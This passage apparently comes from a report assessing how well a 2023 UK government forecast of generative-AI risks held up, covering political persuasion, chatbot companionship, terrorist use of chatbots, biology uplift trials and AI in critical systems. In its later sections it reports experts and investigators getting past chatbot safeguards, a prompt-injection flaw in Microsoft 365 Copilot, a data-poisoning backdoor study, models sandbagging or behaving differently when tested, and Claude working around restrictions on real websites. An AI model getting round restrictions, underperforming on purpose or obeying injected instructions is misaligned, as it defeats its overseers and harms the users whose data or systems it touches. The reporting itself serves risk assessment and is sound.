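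The experiments probably overstate how much conversational AI sways political beliefs in practice, because the researchers paid people to take part. Participants could have stopped after two exchanges and still collected their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so the money alone doesn't explain why they kept talking. Still, they had signed up for a study, and the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), announcing the paper's publication in *Science*, noted that people might not choose to hold long, demanding conversations about politics in everyday life.

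Evidence on how people use chatbots for politics supports that doubt. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seeking information, writing and processing documents accounted for 89.5% of what users typed about political subjects. Much of this involved dealing with public institutions, and little of it was debate.

People seem to learn from chatbots when they use them to research political topics. In a trial with 1,147 people, Luettgau and colleagues asked participants to research two of four political topics using either a chatbot or a search engine. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale before and after the research. Research widened the gap between belief in true statements and belief in false ones by about a quarter of a point. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, close to zero.

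The trial does not quite prove that the two methods are equivalent. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference below 0.05 as negligible, but the plausible range for the true difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so either method could still have a small advantage.

In a further experiment, a chatbot instructed to be persuasive changed people's beliefs no more than the same chatbot without those instructions. The larger persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues did find an effect, but it compared a persuasive conversation with no conversation, while both groups in this experiment talked to a chatbot. People researching a topic may also be harder to steer than people discussing an opinion.

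American studies had similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found that people learned roughly as much about crime rates and vaccine safety from ChatGPT as from Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that could draw on the official guide to the November 2024 referendums. Those voters answered detailed questions better and were less overconfident than voters who had an ordinary digital guide. Because that chatbot had a reliable source, the result may not apply to the chatbots voters usually use.

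UK AISI acknowledges that other studies have found chatbots do increase belief in misinformation, and it considers the question open. Its own trial was limited to short sessions and a handful of models in one country.

### Votes and trust

An election result alone cannot show how many votes AI changed, because voters also see thousands of other messages and cast their ballots in secret. Researchers can give some voters a chatbot and others a search engine, but they cannot rerun a national election without AI.

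A large effect in an experiment can become much smaller across an electorate. As a rough calculation, suppose one voter in a hundred had a persuasive conversation with an AI system a month before an election, it moved their opinion by 9.4 points out of 100, and 40% of the effect lasted. Average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.04 points (9.4 × 0.4 × 0.01). That shift would be on one issue and might not change votes, since people often disagree with the party they vote for. If half of all voters had such a conversation, the average would move by nearly two points, which could matter a great deal. The effect therefore depends mostly on how many people take part.

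Among people who had used chatbots for political information before the 2024 election, 40% told Luettgau and colleagues that it had influenced their voting intentions, and most of those said it had encouraged them to vote. These accounts are suggestive but weak evidence, because people are poor judges of what influences them, and someone who asks a chatbot about an election may have been planning to vote anyway.

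Trust is even harder to study. The same researchers measured trust in institutions, experts, the media and technology, and found no difference between people who used chatbots and people who used search engines. But the research sessions averaged less than 20 minutes, and the government was worried about the gradual effect of being surrounded by fake content, which a short trial cannot test.

AI may well have done harm that nobody could measure. Fact-checkers can count only the fakes they recognise, and they cannot see private conversations with chatbots. Some of the harm may also come from people disbelieving genuine material, which a count of synthetic videos would not include. The UK government pointed out in 2023 that people were already dismissing real recordings as deepfakes, and cited a case in which Tesla's lawyers had told a court that statements by Elon Musk might be fake.

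The argument that people overestimated the harm starts from the fact that disinformation was already cheap to produce before generative AI, as the government's own discussion paper said. If propagandists already had more lies than they could get people to read, producing them more cheaply would not help much. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concluded that widespread concerns about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated".

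The sceptics have the better evidence on elections up to the end of 2025. Few voters relied on chatbots for political information, those who did probably learned from them, and the persuasion that worked in experiments needed long conversations that people rarely seek out. The sceptics' case is weaker on public trust, where evidence of harm is lacking mostly because it is hard to look for.

This also counts against the prediction that political risks would become as significant as digital ones. By the end of 2025, investigators had traced AI-assisted hacking to particular victims and thefts. There is no comparable case in the research on persuasion and misinformation of AI content demonstrably changing a political outcome. The prediction can't be scored numerically because it was made without a probability, but it looks wrong for 2025.

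### Emotional reliance on chatbots

The forecast omits the societal risk of people relying on AI for emotional support or social interaction. In a UK AISI survey of 2,028 people, representative of the UK population, 33% had used AI for these purposes in the past year. About 8% did so every week and 4% every day.

Using a chatbot for company is not harmful in itself, and many users describe good experiences, but some seem to depend on it. UK AISI studied an online forum for users of Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. During one outage, posts rose more than thirtyfold from the usual 33 or so an hour, and many people described anxiety, depression or restlessness, or said they were neglecting their responsibilities. People who post during an outage are probably among the most attached users, so the forum shows that dependence exists but not how common it is.

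The government's 2023 discussion paper described a companion chatbot that quickly built trust and intimacy with its users, one of whom was "happily retired from human relationships". But the paper treated this as a way AI might one day manipulate people, rather than as a harm that was already possible.

The two concerns may be connected. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that many people would talk to an AI system long enough for it to change their political views. People who turn to a chatbot every day for company are already in the habit of talking to it, although the survey did not cover whether they discuss politics or are easier to persuade.

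## Terrorism, weapons and AI in critical systems

The UK government wrote in 2023 that generative AI "has the potential to enhance terrorist capabilities", listing propaganda, radicalisation, recruitment, funding, weapons development and attack planning. No outcome could refute that claim, because it concerns only potential. The government also made a testable prediction that terrorists' dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" remain an impediment to using AI for sophisticated physical attacks. Two bombings in the United States in 2025 bear on both statements, because investigators obtained records of what the bombers had asked chatbots.

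### Attackers who consulted chatbots

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself just before his Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). The explosion slightly injured seven people and did almost no damage to the hotel.

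The local sheriff called the use of AI a "game changer", according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in a statement carried by Scripps News that the chatbot had given information already public online and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. If the information was already public, ChatGPT saved a trained soldier some time. The questions police described don't suggest he would have failed without it.

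Guy Edward Bartkus set off a bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. The explosion killed him, injured four people and destroyed the clinic's building. Records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus had researched how to make powerful explosions, according to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. Prosecutors alleged that another man, Daniel Park, sent him large quantities of an explosive ingredient and spent two weeks at his home, where they ran experiments in a garage.

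Park allegedly had his own recipe. Police sources also described Bartkus as skilled at assembling explosive devices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb* (2025). KIRO 7 reported that Park died in custody, so no court tested the allegations.

The chatbot was therefore one of several sources of instruction for a man who already had the skill. The prediction about supply chains held, since AI could not deliver the materials, but the impediment was weak if a like-minded man from an internet forum could overcome it by sending them in the post. At 97.5%, the prediction scores about 0.001. It would have been hard to get wrong, because every bomb needs materials and the government did not say how large the impediment would be.

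Jonathan Hall (2025), Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, wrote in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* that AI's help with planning attacks might be "incremental rather than dramatic" and would matter most to people acting alone. Chatbots make things up and refuse some requests, and he thought concerns about secrecy might deter terrorists from using online models.

Hall knew of only one case in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed planning an attack. Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen, had told a chatbot his purpose, and it replied "That's very wise", offering encouragement but no technical help. A court sentenced him in October 2023, the month the government published its forecast. Hall considered radicalisation by chatbot the hardest problem for the law, partly because nothing in a private conversation with a machine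 is published to another person, so the offences of encouraging terrorism do not cover it.

That count was probably out of date when the government published it in July 2025. Hall (2026) says in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* that he usually delivers his draft in November, which would put the draft with this count before both American bombings. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, said that would-be terrorists "already try to harness AI" for propaganda, weapons research and scouting targets (RNZ, 2025). He also warned against "hype and scaremongering".

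More cases from the forecast period came to light in 2026. McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports a finding by Tech Against Terrorism, a non-governmental organisation, that a group aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. A boy who planned an attack in Sydney in 2024, when he had just turned 14, said he had used AI for his plans. Hindustan Times' *Teen who admitted planning terror attack in Sydney says he used AI* (2026) covered his sentencing two years later, so the record for 2025 may still be incomplete.

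By November 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had counted more than 30 public cases of people using AI to prepare or commit violence and linked them to more than 70 deaths, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*. The count does not show how many of those deaths would have happened without AI.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

The UK government expected practical barriers to chemical, biological and radiological weapons to persist. It named components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge (skills that are learned by doing and hard to write down). But it added that these barriers had been falling and that AI "could accelerate this trend". It gave no probability for either statement.

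AI has made the written part of laboratory work much easier. In early 2024, models first outscored people with biology PhDs on UK AISI's open-ended biology questions, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than those experts. The institute also asked non-experts to write a protocol (step-by-step instructions) for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people using frontier models as for people using only the internet (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9).

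Multiplying the odds by 4.7 multiplies the success rate by less than 4.7. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.25 (20 to 80). The odds with AI would have been about 1.18, a success rate of 54%.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI also helps people do the physical work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use frontier models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

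Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. AI seemed to help with parts of the work. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps monitored. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

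So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their chance of detecting a tripling was 73%, so they would probably have noticed an effect as large as the one UK AISI found for written protocols.

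A good plan can fail in the laboratory because every step has to work. Someone with a 60% chance of success at each of five steps will complete all five about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Novices may also fail to recognise bad advice. In the trial, models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and people using AI requested the correct materials at about the same rate as people without it. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

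Tests of written answers miss most of these problems. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models. But a beginner who doesn't know what has gone wrong would use the model very differently from an expert who can write a precise question.

UK AISI's laboratory studies give somewhat more reason for concern. Novices with access to a model could succeed at hard tasks, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success in the cell-growing task. The heavier users in the institute's studies may have succeeded more often because they were more persistent.

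On this evidence, the government was right that hands-on skill would remain a barrier up to 2025. The trial did not test what the government said about components and equipment, because the researchers provided both. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit in the laboratory, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

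### Safeguards and the absence of attacks

Participants in the trial used models without safety classifiers, separate programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones. Meanwhile, AI companies were strengthening safeguards on their public products. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI added safeguards against biological misuse when it launched ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies called these measures precautions, and neither had established that its model could give a novice the help it feared.

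UK AISI's experts tried to get past the safeguards against biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for the first and more than seven hours for the second. But they found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often much weaker, and those of more capable models were not reliably harder to get past.

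Those weaknesses remained after the forecast period. US government investigators posed as members of the public and asked four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, to help plan a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the power grid. All four helped, according to *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026).

No AI-assisted biological attack from the forecast period is publicly known, but this is weak evidence about the danger because such attacks are so rare. If AI doubled the yearly chance of one from 1% to 2%, the chance of a year without an attack would fall only from 99% to 98%, so one year without an attack would barely help us distinguish between the two rates. We also can't tell from the absence of known attacks whether the safeguards worked or nobody tried.

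### AI inside other systems

The UK government thought physical risks would "likely" rise (a 55–75% chance) as generative AI was built into more physical systems, including critical infrastructure. It said this AI could introduce weaknesses such as prompt injection, data poisoning, data leaks and decisions based on false output.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that it obeys the attacker instead of its user. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the material as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee. If Copilot later read that email while answering the employee's question, it could send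 confidential data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. An attacker plants text where developers are likely to collect training data, so that the model learns something they did not intend. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a particular phrase. The same number worked for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger ones were trained on far more text. An attacker may therefore not need to control a fixed share of the training data. The study does not show that so few documents could teach a model to do something more dangerous.

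False output can cause trouble without an attacker. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that had cost about A$440,000. The report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used generative AI. The report was about a computer system that helps to penalise welfare recipients, so officials could have relied on the errors in decisions about vulnerable people.

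The NCSC judged in May 2025 that the growing use of AI in British technology, particularly in critical national infrastructure, "almost certainly" gave attackers more to exploit. It warned that prompt injection could already help attackers move from an AI system into the systems connected to it. It estimated a 40–50% chance that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences failed to keep up.

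The damage from a prompt injection depends on what the AI system can do. The system might leak a document if it can read files, or give money away if it can make payments. UK AISI studied more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI systems to financial services or data. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let agents take actions, such as transferring assets or trading, rather than only read and analyse information. The institute did not check whether the tools worked as advertised, and a listing does not show how many people used a tool.

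Neither the NCSC nor UK AISI described a case in which generative AI built into infrastructure had caused physical harm. The government's prediction could still be right, because a risk can rise without anyone getting hurt, and the NCSC's judgement suggests this one did. But the government did not say how to measure physical risk, so the prediction gets no score.

### Unpredictable behaviour

The UK government also expected unanticipated risks because AI systems are hard to predict. In 2025, evidence of such risks came mostly from controlled tests. UK AISI measured some of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on simplified tasks, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models could also "sandbag" (deliberately underperform in a test) when researchers told them to.

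The institute found no evidence of models trying to do either of these things unprompted. It searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no reasoning about underperforming on purpose, although this method could miss a model that did not write its reasoning down. In a few cases, models recognised that they were being tested and acted differently.

In October 2025 McCallum said MI5 had begun work on the potential risk from rogue AI systems, according to LBC's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI*. He said he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", but that it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm.

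In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.
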